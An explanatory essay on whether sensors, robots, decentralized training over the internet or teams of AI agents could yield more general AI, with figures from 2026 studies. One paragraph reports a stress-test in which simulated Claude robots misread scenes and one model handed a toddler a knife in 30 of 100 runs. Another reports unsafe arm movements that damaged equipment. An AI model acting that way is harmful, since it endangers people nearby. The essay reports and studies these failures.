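Suppose a lamp reports once a minute and changes state twice a day, at unpredictable times. The chance of a change in any minute is then 2 in 1,440. The information in a report is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability of what the lamp reported. A report of no change carries 0.002 bits and a report of a change carries 9.5, so a whole day of reports carries about 22 bits, less than the 24 bits a computer normally uses to store three letters. A billion such lamps would yield at most 2.7 gigabytes of new information a day, about as much as one high-definition film. The actual amount would be smaller because many people go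 to bed at similar times.

Cameras and microphones yield far more data, but no single organization holds the data from all these devices. A car typically sends its data to the manufacturer, a meter to the electricity company and a shelf label to the retailer. IoT Analytics reports that General Motors had more than 16 million connected vehicles by 2021, but a carmaker has commercial and legal reasons not to pool its customers' journey data with a rival's. Network operators carry data for many companies, and five of them managed 83% of mobile-network IoT connections in 2024, according to IoT Business News. But the data is often encrypted, and the operators have no right to train a model on it.

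### From a wristband to a diagnosis

Wearable devices are a better source, because one company can hold records from millions of people. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, describe SensorFM, a model from Google that learned from such records in four steps:

1. Wearable devices recorded signals from five kinds of sensor, minute by minute, on 5 million people.
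2. The researchers needed something for the model to predict. Labels, such as a doctor's diagnosis for each record, are expensive and usually impossible to add later. So they used self-supervised learning, in which software hides parts of a record and the model has to fill them in.
3. Training compared each guess with the hidden reading and adjusted the model to reduce the error. The largest version had 100 million adjustable numbers.
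4. The researchers then froze the model and trained a small, simple predictor on top of it for each health question, using the few thousand people whose diagnoses or test results they did have.

The data came to 2 billion hours. (The paper also gives a figure of more than a trillion minutes, but 2 billion hours is only 120 billion minutes.) SensorFM's predictions beat those from hand-designed measurements on 34 of 35 tasks, which covered the heart, metabolism, sleep, mental health, lifestyle and demographics. In a harder comparison, SensorFM beat predictors that had only demographic facts about the person on 24 of 30 tasks. Bigger models did better, and on the full dataset the largest had 31% less error in filling gaps than the smallest.

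Skill therefore carried over from one health question to another, but all 35 tasks concern the person wearing the device. *Inertia-1* (2026), which used more than 18.2 million hours of motion recordings, also covers only tasks about the wearer. Its 15 test datasets cover recognizing activities, predicting disease and detecting freezing of gait, when a person suddenly can't take a step. Neither project shows its model doing anything outside health and movement, such as finding a fault in a pump.

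Narayanswamy and colleagues also connected SensorFM to a health assistant built on Google's Gemini language model. Clinicians found the summaries the assistant wrote with SensorFM's predictions safer and more personal than those it wrote from the raw data, and preferred them. Other language-model agents wrote and tested the code for the predictors in more than 30,000 experiments. Merging the technologies brought a real benefit, but SensorFM supplies predictions to the combined system, and the system's general ability comes from the language models.

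### How a robot model turns pictures into movement

A model might learn more from robots than from wristbands, because a robot can act and record what happens. Most recent robot models are vision-language-action models. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces them to Google's RT-2 of 2023. To make RT-2, Google's researchers took a language model that could already process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

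Each demonstration pairs what the robot's camera saw with how the robot moved. The model learns to turn an instruction such as "pick up the banana" and a camera image into numbers that give the gripper's position and rotation. The robot moves there, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats. The largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks, such as catching a slipping cup.

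Developers have since collected much more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used over 100,000 hours of real robot movement. Its model completed 57.4% of trials on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, which was 10.8 percentage points more than the previous best. The same model scored only 14% on RoboDojo, another simulated test, so a single success rate is weak evidence of how general a robot is. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) examined the winner of a 2025 contest in simulated housework and relied mainly on a score for partial progress, because the models so rarely finished a whole task.

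### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, a California robot maker, tested humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had never collected data. The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the toys, towels and bedding were all new to the model, partial success earned no credit, and a run counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

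Figure's robots completed 237 of 420 attempts at chores, or 56%, according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Their model was trained first on Index, a collection of videos of human behavior, and then on each chore. Figure also tested a model with the same design and chore training but without the training on Index, and it succeeded about 9% of the time.

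Figure's comparison is good evidence that physical data matters. Unlike the company's previous model, Helix 2.5 did not start from a language model, so most of its success in unfamiliar homes came from video of people moving and handling things. Index also shows that connected devices are useful to a learning system when people use them to film everyday actions for training, whereas a lamp or a meter reports whatever it happens to measure. People record the videos with a phone app and wearable cameras, and by Figure's account they add about 35 minutes of footage every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day.

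But Figure ran the test itself, and it covered only three chores, each of which needed its own further training. Folding towels in any home is a broader skill than folding them in one home, but it is still one kind of task. Robots in workplaces have done even narrower tasks. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory, Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding, about 72 an hour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW added safety barriers for the robot.

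### A general-purpose model at the controls

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra turned out to be able to control robots directly, although OpenAI had promoted it mainly for computer work. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra received camera images and the arms' positions, and replied with the next target for each gripper. Ordinary software then calculated the joint movements. The researchers gave Astra no robot training, yet over 2,100 trials it had a higher average success rate than any of the 40 specialized models on the public leaderboard, the best of which was DM0.5.

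| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** |

Astra arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no specialized model exceeded 5%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best specialized model. It never succeeded at tic-tac-toe, presumably because of difficulty handling the pieces rather than the game itself. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that Astra could have lost first place if there had been a couple more precision tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms, but stopped after unsafe movements damaged equipment.

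Much of this clumsiness came from the software around the model. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed that software without retraining Astra or adding another robot model to guide the arms. They let Astra keep every image from the current attempt and made the arm stop after about 0.8 seconds of movement so that Astra could look again. They also gave it distance estimates and let it calculate positions with code. Astra's score, which includes partial credit, rose from 29.7 to 50.3, and its precision score exceeded DM0.5's leaderboard result, although Wang and colleagues ran fewer trials.

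The distance estimates helped most. In 42 trials, they cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16, even when another program estimated the distances from ordinary camera images and was off by tens of centimeters. Astra could apparently work out what to do with a cup but couldn't locate it precisely. The estimates partly corrected this without giving Astra any experience of handling cups.

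Astra also led a simulated test by Nvidia, with a success rate of 74.8%, against 51.0% for the best specialized model on that leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Each success cost about $36 in computing fees. A simpler setup cost about $2 and succeeded 66.3% of the time, but it took over 18 seconds to compute each move. The specialized model π0.5 takes only milliseconds, but it succeeded in only 28% of trials. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra and π0.5 together completed 48% of selected RoboDojo trials, with Astra correcting the target and preparing the grip before π0.5 took over.

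Humanoid robots show the same gap between knowing what to do and handling objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid. Each model practiced a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and it succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together put only five dishes in the rack. None finished loading the laundry.

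*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by giving Astra a real humanoid with ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening drawers. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot collected coffee bags, threw away spoiled milk and found someone's medicine. The demonstration covered two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and the robot stood still while Astra was thinking, as Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* notes.

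### Predicting the next moment

A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene, usually given an action a robot might take. Developers train it much like a language model, but with video instead of text. For example, the model might receive video of a ball rolling toward the edge of a table and have to predict what happens next. A robot can use the trained model to plan. Software proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and the robot takes the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

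Errors accumulate when a robot predicts many steps ahead. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, 100 steps in a row have only a 37% chance of all being right (0.99¹⁰⁰). Robots therefore usually plan a short way ahead, act, look and plan again. Much of what a camera records, such as the flutter of leaves, is also unpredictable and unimportant, so some designs predict a compressed description of the scene instead of every pixel.

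World action models, which predict both the coming images and the robot's movements, have performed respectably but have not taken the lead. OpenWAM-α came fifth in the RoboDojo comparison by Zhang and colleagues, with an average success rate of 12%, though it ranked first at tic-tac-toe with 59%. OpenAI's researchers had expected video models such as Sora to be the best route to robots, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). The company now says general models like Astra work directly, and in November it confirmed it had moved its separate robotics team into other groups. Its decision is weak evidence against world models, because it was cutting costs at the time and had dropped Sora.

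### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the view that text alone cannot lead to human-level intelligence. He often compares a language model with a child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

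A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the text used to train a very large language model, which a person would need more than 100,000 years to read. From that visual data, the child has learned that unsupported things fall and that hidden things still exist. People seldom write such knowledge down in full, because everyone has it. LeCun concludes that a machine must learn world models from video and other sensory data, and use them to plan.

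Counting bytes gives only weak evidence, because most of what reaches the eye is as predictable as the lamp's reports. LeCun replies that a learner needs this redundancy because it learns from predictable patterns. Video does have far more structure to discover than a lamp's reports. But people who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else without visual data. They still have touch, hearing and a body that moves, so their case is stronger evidence against the importance of vision than against the need for physical contact.

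The record of models trained mostly on text is harder to reconcile with LeCun's view. These models have helped prove famous conjectures, and Astra learned the wordless ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than a typical person. When Astra needed to predict what the guards in one game would do, it wrote a program that was a small world model. Models' skill with robots has also improved along with their general ability. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog without help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was completing the robot-dog tasks by itself about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had.

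None of this refutes the literal claim about text alone, because the leading models also train on images, and OpenAI's training data for Astra may have included robot recordings. Fluency in language was not enough, since GPT-5.5 succeeded in less than 1% of RoboDojo trials with the same controls as Astra. Williams links Astra's skill at robotics to a jump in spatial reasoning that first showed in the 3D models it made of houses and car transmissions. If Williams is right, a model can learn a lot about space from data on a computer, without a body.

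LeCun's supporters can cite evidence that models apply rules much better to a room described in text than to one they have to see for themselves. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then in a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the text versions. In the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

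### Whether a body makes a different kind of system

Astra's success shows that a model can acquire broad abilities, including some control of robots, without years of steady physical contact with the world. Such contact improves precise gripping, quick reactions and judging where objects are, all of which Astra does badly. These skills matter a great deal for chores such as loading a dishwasher. They would also matter for AGI if its definition included physical work, but most definitions cover only cognitive tasks.

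Models that learn mainly from sensors and robots have so far been narrower than language models. SensorFM answers questions about health, and Helix 2.5 has demonstrated three chores. They learn the same way language models do, so nothing in their design marks them as a separate kind of intelligence. Future models may combine text with far more video and robot data, which would probably make them more capable than today's. The evidence suggests that they would be further developments of current general-purpose models.

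A robot that kept learning from everything it did would be a bigger departure from narrow AI, but the tests so far have not involved one. Figure used a single fixed version of its model for each chore in all 30 homes, as a fair test required, so making beds in the earlier homes did not improve the model for the later ones.

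## Training one model across many connected devices

Connected devices can calculate as well as collect data, and many of them sit idle for most of the day. Pooling their computation to train one model over the internet is called decentralized training. If it worked on a large enough scale, nobody would need a giant data center to train a general model.

Plenty of hardware exists. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia data-center chip. The largest single data center held the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. A network using a tenth of the remaining chips would have about five times that data center's capacity. The difficulty is getting scattered machines to work on the same model.

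### Why the links are the bottleneck

In the simplest method, called data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model. Training repeats four steps:

1. Each machine takes a different share of the examples and measures its copy's errors.
2. From those errors, it calculates a change for each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters.
3. The machines send one another their changes and average them.
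4. Every machine applies the average, so the copies stay identical.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one huge machine had processed all the examples. But each machine has to send as many changes as the model has parameters, and it has to do so at every update. Epoch AI works this out for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on home connections that upload 60 million bits a second. Each change takes 32 bits, and the factor of 2 covers sending and receiving:

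2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, point out that the links between chips in one data center server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second. Those links are tens of thousands of times faster than the home connection. Messages inside a data center also arrive within millionths of a second, while a round trip over the internet takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Faster processors would not help, because they would finish their calculations sooner and then wait the same eight days.

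### Synchronizing rarely

One remedy is to have the machines communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each machine makes many updates to its own copy of the model before the machines average the results. In tests, machines could make up to 500 updates between averages with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. In the DeepSeek example, that alone would reduce 5,000 years to about 10.

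The loss arises because each copy adapts to different examples, and an average of the resulting models is usually a little worse than a single model updated on all the examples throughout training. The loss also grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI cites results showing that going from one machine to eight is equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the same pattern held up to 10,000 machines, they would need about six times as much computation as a data center to reach the same quality. This estimate is only a rough guide because it extrapolates far beyond eight machines.

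### Sending compressed updates

The machines can also send less each time. They can round each change to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, did both. Their software divided most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position:

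Uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

The compressed version is 146 times smaller. Each machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next round, so small changes that keep recurring are eventually sent. The machines synchronized every 30 updates, which brought the total reduction in data sent to about 4,400-fold. The same reduction would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to a little over one.

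Compression makes each shared update less precise, and some changes arrive late, but the damage seems modest. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model that combined DiLoCo with 8-bit updates, would score about 98 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, similar to an ordinary model from the same period with about the same training computation. More extreme methods, such as 1-bit updates, remain unproven on large models.

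### Splitting the layers

Neither remedy helps a machine with too little memory to hold the whole model. It can still take part if developers split the model's layers into stages. The first machine runs the first few layers and passes on the result, the next machine runs the next few, and so on until the last one measures the error. Corrections then travel back along the same route, and each machine stores and adjusts only its own layers.

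The drawback is constant communication, because no stage can start on a batch until the previous stage has finished with it. In Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained this way, each transfer of 4,096 tokens between stages would have been 671 million bits and taken more than three seconds at 200 million bits a second. They therefore restricted the layers' outputs so that about 50 numbers per token carried the information that would normally take 5,120, making each transfer about 100 times smaller.

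This restriction limits how the model can represent text. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same dimensions would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues compared it with a model trained in a single cluster under the same restriction, so their comparison doesn't measure how much the restriction reduced quality.

Splitting a model across machines works better as the model grows. If designers double the width of every layer, the data passed between machines doubles, but the calculation for each layer roughly quadruples, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

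### Spreading out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which follows the training on text, is easier to distribute because most of the work is attempting problems. A machine can download the model, write many attempts, and send back the text, which is much smaller than a full set of parameter changes. The model it uses can be a few updates old.

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in this way with attempts from more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI. But the run started from a model that another company had already trained to predict text, so the network did only the later stage of training.

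### Three models trained over the internet

A standard rule estimates the computation in a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out the corrections. The table applies the rule to three runs and compares them with 10²⁶ FLOP, a useful reference point for recent leading models.

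| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Machines at one time | up to 14 servers | up to 20 groups of chips | about 60 from contributors, 44 from Pluralis |
| Estimated FLOP | 6.0 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 10²⁶ FLOP is larger by | 1,700 times | 210 times | 3,900 times |

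For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than the rule gives.

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, shows how well compression can work. Its participants synchronized for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computation, whereas INTELLECT-1 needed about 8 minutes after every 38, although its model was one-seventh the size. Covenant-72B also let strangers join, so its organizers had to guard against useless or dishonest contributions. Software applied a sample of the submitted updates to the model and measured whether each one reduced the error. An update that helped more on random text than on the text assigned to its sender got a negative score, because the sender had probably copied someone else's work.

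The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. The result shows that a network can train a capable language model, though one nearly three years behind the leading companies' models. It doesn't prove that internet training is more efficient, because although Covenant-72B used a little over half as much computation, it also benefited from newer training text.

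Each participant in Covenant-72B's training run needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center chips that together cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the run in effect joined small data centers rather than ordinary households. An average of 17 participants contributed to each update.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the idea of pooling everyone's devices. Between May 14 and June 23, 2026, 330 contributor machines took part, mostly with graphics cards sold to consumers and professionals. They joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left at once, the model's error rose briefly, then fell back without intervention. The network could handle only about 60 contributors at a time, and 404 of the 612 clients that asked to join never got in.

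The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a cluster of H100s. Much of the slowdown came from waiting. Machines with the longest network delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, partly because they tended to have slower cards. Bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference. The model's error stayed slightly above that of a comparison run in a single cluster, though the comparison run covered less than half of the training.

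Pluralis-8B still depended on its organizer, Pluralis, which ran the first and last stages and kept four of its own machines in each of the others. The first and last stages held 30% of the pooled computing power. In the other stages, only Pluralis's machines did the averaging, because a contributor that dropped out partway through would have ruined the result for the others. Half of the contributors' machines had more than 500 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has, so many of them were probably servers.

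### The distance to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought it was unlikely to catch up this decade.

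Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, these include some models that advanced the frontier, and some took far less. Such a frontier model therefore used at most 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, rather than 1,000 times as much. On Epoch AI's growth rates, decentralized runs gain on the frontier fourfold each year, so they would close a 210-fold gap in a little under four years.

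But those growth rates may no longer hold. INTELLECT-1's technical report came out in December 2024. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues called the largest run of its kind, followed 15 months later and used eight times the computation. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they show no sign of the 20-fold growth that catching up would require.

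Anthropic's figure also doesn't describe the whole industry. McCandlish said he did not know other developers' numbers and believed Anthropic trained more efficiently than they did. The gap with the largest runs elsewhere could still be 1,000 or more.

McCandlish credits many of the recent gains to better algorithms, which companies usually keep secret. This makes the smaller gap in computation less encouraging, because a volunteer network that reached 10²⁶ FLOP with published methods would probably still get a weaker model than Anthropic's.

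Decentralized developers would also have to find enough computing power. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, achieved about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table shows how long different systems would take to perform 10²⁶ operations at the rates Epoch AI gives.

| System | Operations per second | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Templar, late 2025 | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 years |
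| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 16 months |
| Leading data center, late 2025 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |

Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. Epoch AI concluded that a network of its size could not train a frontier model of 2025. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that conclusion, because a model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the 10²⁶ limit, would take only about 100 days to train on such a network. But Folding@home's computers could work on separate pieces of the problem, while machines training one model have to keep exchanging updates.

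Paying participants might attract more hardware than relying on volunteers. Participants in Covenant-72B's training received rewards through a blockchain. Bitcoin's network also pays its participants, and Epoch AI notes that people have invested about $30 billion in equipment for it. The same amount would buy a data center capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. The Bitcoin example shows how much money a decentralized network can attract, but not that Bitcoin's existing machines could train a model, since they are built for a different calculation.

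### Thirty iPhones and a data-center chip

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* that phones could help train large models. An H100 chip performs 59.3 trillion operations a second at 32-bit precision and an iPhone 16 performs about 2 trillion, so about 30 phones match one chip. The researchers calculate that 60,723 phones, working together under ideal conditions, would match the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3.

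But developers now do most training arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer, and data-center chips have special circuits for it. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 17 times its 32-bit speed. A generous assumption for a phone's graphics processor is that it runs twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32.

| Precision | H100 (trillion/s) | iPhone 16 (trillion/s) | Phones per chip | Phones for 2,048 chips |
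|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 59.3 | 2 | 30 | 61,000 |
| 16-bit | 990 | 4 (assumed) | 250 | 507,000 |

The number of phones rises about eightfold. If the phones gained no speed at lower precision, that number would double again to about a million. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits, which would widen the gap further. Phones have separate circuits for AI, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that current phone chips are designed to run models efficiently rather than to train them.

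Each phone would also have to upload its updates. Even with Covenant-72B's compression, one update for a 671-billion-parameter model is 18 gigabytes, which takes 41 minutes to send at 60 million bits a second. If the phones synchronized only once every 500 steps, each would send 470 updates over the whole run, totaling 8.6 terabytes and taking 13 days of continuous uploading. A good home connection could handle that, but few mobile data plans would allow it. Nobody has shown that half a million copies could train separately for 500 steps at a time and still be averaged into a good model.

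Phones also have too little memory for this arrangement. An iPhone 16 has 8 gigabytes, while DeepSeek-V3's parameters alone fill about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits. Training also requires storing the corrections and other running totals, which typically brings the memory needed to about 16 bytes per parameter, so one copy would fill the memory of more than 1,300 phones.

The phones would have to split the model among them, which requires faster connections. Pluralis-8B had only seven stages, yet its contributors needed at least 200 megabits per second, more than three times Epoch AI's figure for a home upload. Each batch would have to pass through many phones in turn, any of which might drop out when its owner left the house. New contributors to Pluralis-8B also spent 500 updates catching up before their work fully counted. That took about seven hours, at about 50 seconds per update, so a phone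 available only overnight would have little time left to contribute.

Phones could more plausibly train small models or adapt an existing model to their owners. But a small model would not be the powerful new intelligence that merging is claimed to produce.

### Why a thermostat can't take part

The requirements for Pluralis-8B rule out nearly the whole Internet of Things. Besides the fast connection, each contributor needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. A simple sensor or lamp might have half a megabyte of memory, so about 48,000 of them together would have as much memory as the graphics card alone. Many such devices also run on batteries or use radio links designed for a few short messages a day.

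Their numbers don't make up for this. Suppose that each of the world's roughly 21 billion connected devices could perform 100 million operations a second, which is generous for a shelf label or an electricity meter:

21 billion × 100 million ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

That is slightly less than Folding@home's peak and about 1/140 of the computing power of one leading data center, even if every device did nothing else and communication took no time. TVs, cameras and cars can do much more than this, so the true total is higher. But the few devices with a dedicated AI chip usually use it to run models that have already been trained. Most of the computers that could help train a large model are servers and gaming PCs.

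### Whether the resulting model is a different kind of thing

Decentralized training pools computation from many devices. The simplest method produces the same model a single cluster would, apart from rounding differences. The shortcuts that make training over the internet practical produce a similar model, usually with some loss of quality. Spreading the training across many buildings doesn't itself give the model any new ability. Anyone can download Covenant-72B and run it on one suitable server, and its answers don't depend on where it was trained.

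No single contributor to Pluralis-8B held the whole model, so in that sense it existed only in the network. Splitting a model among machines affects who can copy or control it, but the same parameters on one machine would give the same answers.

The data held on devices provides a better argument for a real difference. Shen and colleagues point to forecasts that developers will run out of good public text, perhaps by 2028. They estimate that smartphones produced about 33 billion gigabytes of data over five years, a rough figure that assumes one gigabyte per user. Much of this data is private and never leaves the phone. In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends only parameter changes, so a model could learn from records that no company could collect. Such a model might contain far more information about everyday life than today's models do, but it would still differ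 from them only in what it had learned, not in the kind of intelligence it had.

A network could also keep training as its devices gathered new data, which would give the model the lasting learning that current models lack. That would be a more important change, but it would come from continuous training, which a data center could also do with data that devices sent to it. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, however, each learned from a fixed collection of text and stopped changing when training ended.

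## Whether teams of AI agents are more general than their members

Decentralized training produces one model, but developers can also have several separate models work together in a multi-agent system. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, the members of such a team share a task. If a team had general ability that none of its members had, connecting AI systems would have produced AGI without anyone training a more general model.

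### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility "patchwork AGI". They start from the jagged profile of AI abilities, and from the fact that different agents fail at different things. A network that sends each task to an agent that is good at it could therefore cover the gaps. Their example is a report on a company's finances:

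1. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures.
5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

No agent in the example could produce the report alone. Agents differ in this way because developers give each one tools, instructions and software suited to one kind of work. This makes the agent better at that work but can make it worse at other things. Cost also encourages specialization, since a business has little reason to pay for a leading model when a cheaper specialist is good enough.

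The agents also need a common way to find one another and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues think shared standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. Their examples are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents describe their skills and pass tasks to one another.

According to Tomašev and colleagues, patchwork AGI could develop gradually as a network gains skills, or suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator to a network whose members already had the necessary skills. It might not need an orchestrator, because agents could buy one another's services in a market. People could take part too. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, the researchers would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

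A general intelligence formed from a patchwork of AI agents would have no release date, so researchers have proposed signs that it has arrived. The main sign is that a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents form. A stable cluster is weak evidence by itself, because agents can exchange messages for months without achieving anything.

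Eric Drexler put forward an earlier version of the idea in "Comprehensive AI Services" (2019). He thought superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many services, each limited to certain tasks, than from a single agent. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) instead consider whether a large organization of agents that are already AGIs could become superintelligent, much as a research institute solves problems too big for any one scientist. Such an organization would have to be more capable than its members but not more general, since the members are already general.

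*Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on the patchwork idea and designed to hold millions of agents. Software writes each agent's profile from a role, a qualifier and a task, such as a senior analyst who focuses on privacy and makes charts for financial reports. The profile stays in a database until it is needed for a job, when the software assigns it a language model and tools. Many of the agents are the same few models with different instructions, so a million agents do not have a million different kinds of ability.

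Nie and colleagues argue that no single model can be good at everything. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning algorithm beats all others when performance is averaged over every possible task. But a team of agents is itself an algorithm, so the theorem limits teams just as much as single models. Experiments are needed to find out whether teams do better on the tasks people care about.

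### What a message can add

The value of a message depends on what its reader already knows. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that when all agents hold the same evidence, their conversation cannot add any information about the right answer. Everything they write depends only on that evidence and on chance, so a reader who has the evidence gains nothing from the transcript:

I(answer; transcript | shared evidence) = 0

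Here I is the number of bits that the transcript reveals about the answer to someone who already has the evidence.

The proof assumes a reader who draws every possible conclusion from the evidence, which real models don't do. For example, the number 8,633 determines its factors, but finding that they are 89 and 97 takes work. A discussion can help agents with the same evidence because it makes them do more work, but a single agent can also do more by thinking for longer or trying several times. Only an experiment can show which approach makes better use of the same amount of computation.

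Messages can add information when each agent has a different piece of the evidence. Suppose three agents each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and the answer is the parity of all three, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Let the bits be 1, 0 and 1. An agent that knows only the first two can only guess, because the parity is 1 if the last bit is 0, and 0 if the last bit is 1. Once a message gives it the third bit, it knows that the answer is 0.

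| Bits an agent knows | Chance of guessing the parity | Information about the parity |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 0 bits |
| Two | 50% | 0 bits |
| All three | 100% | 1 bit |

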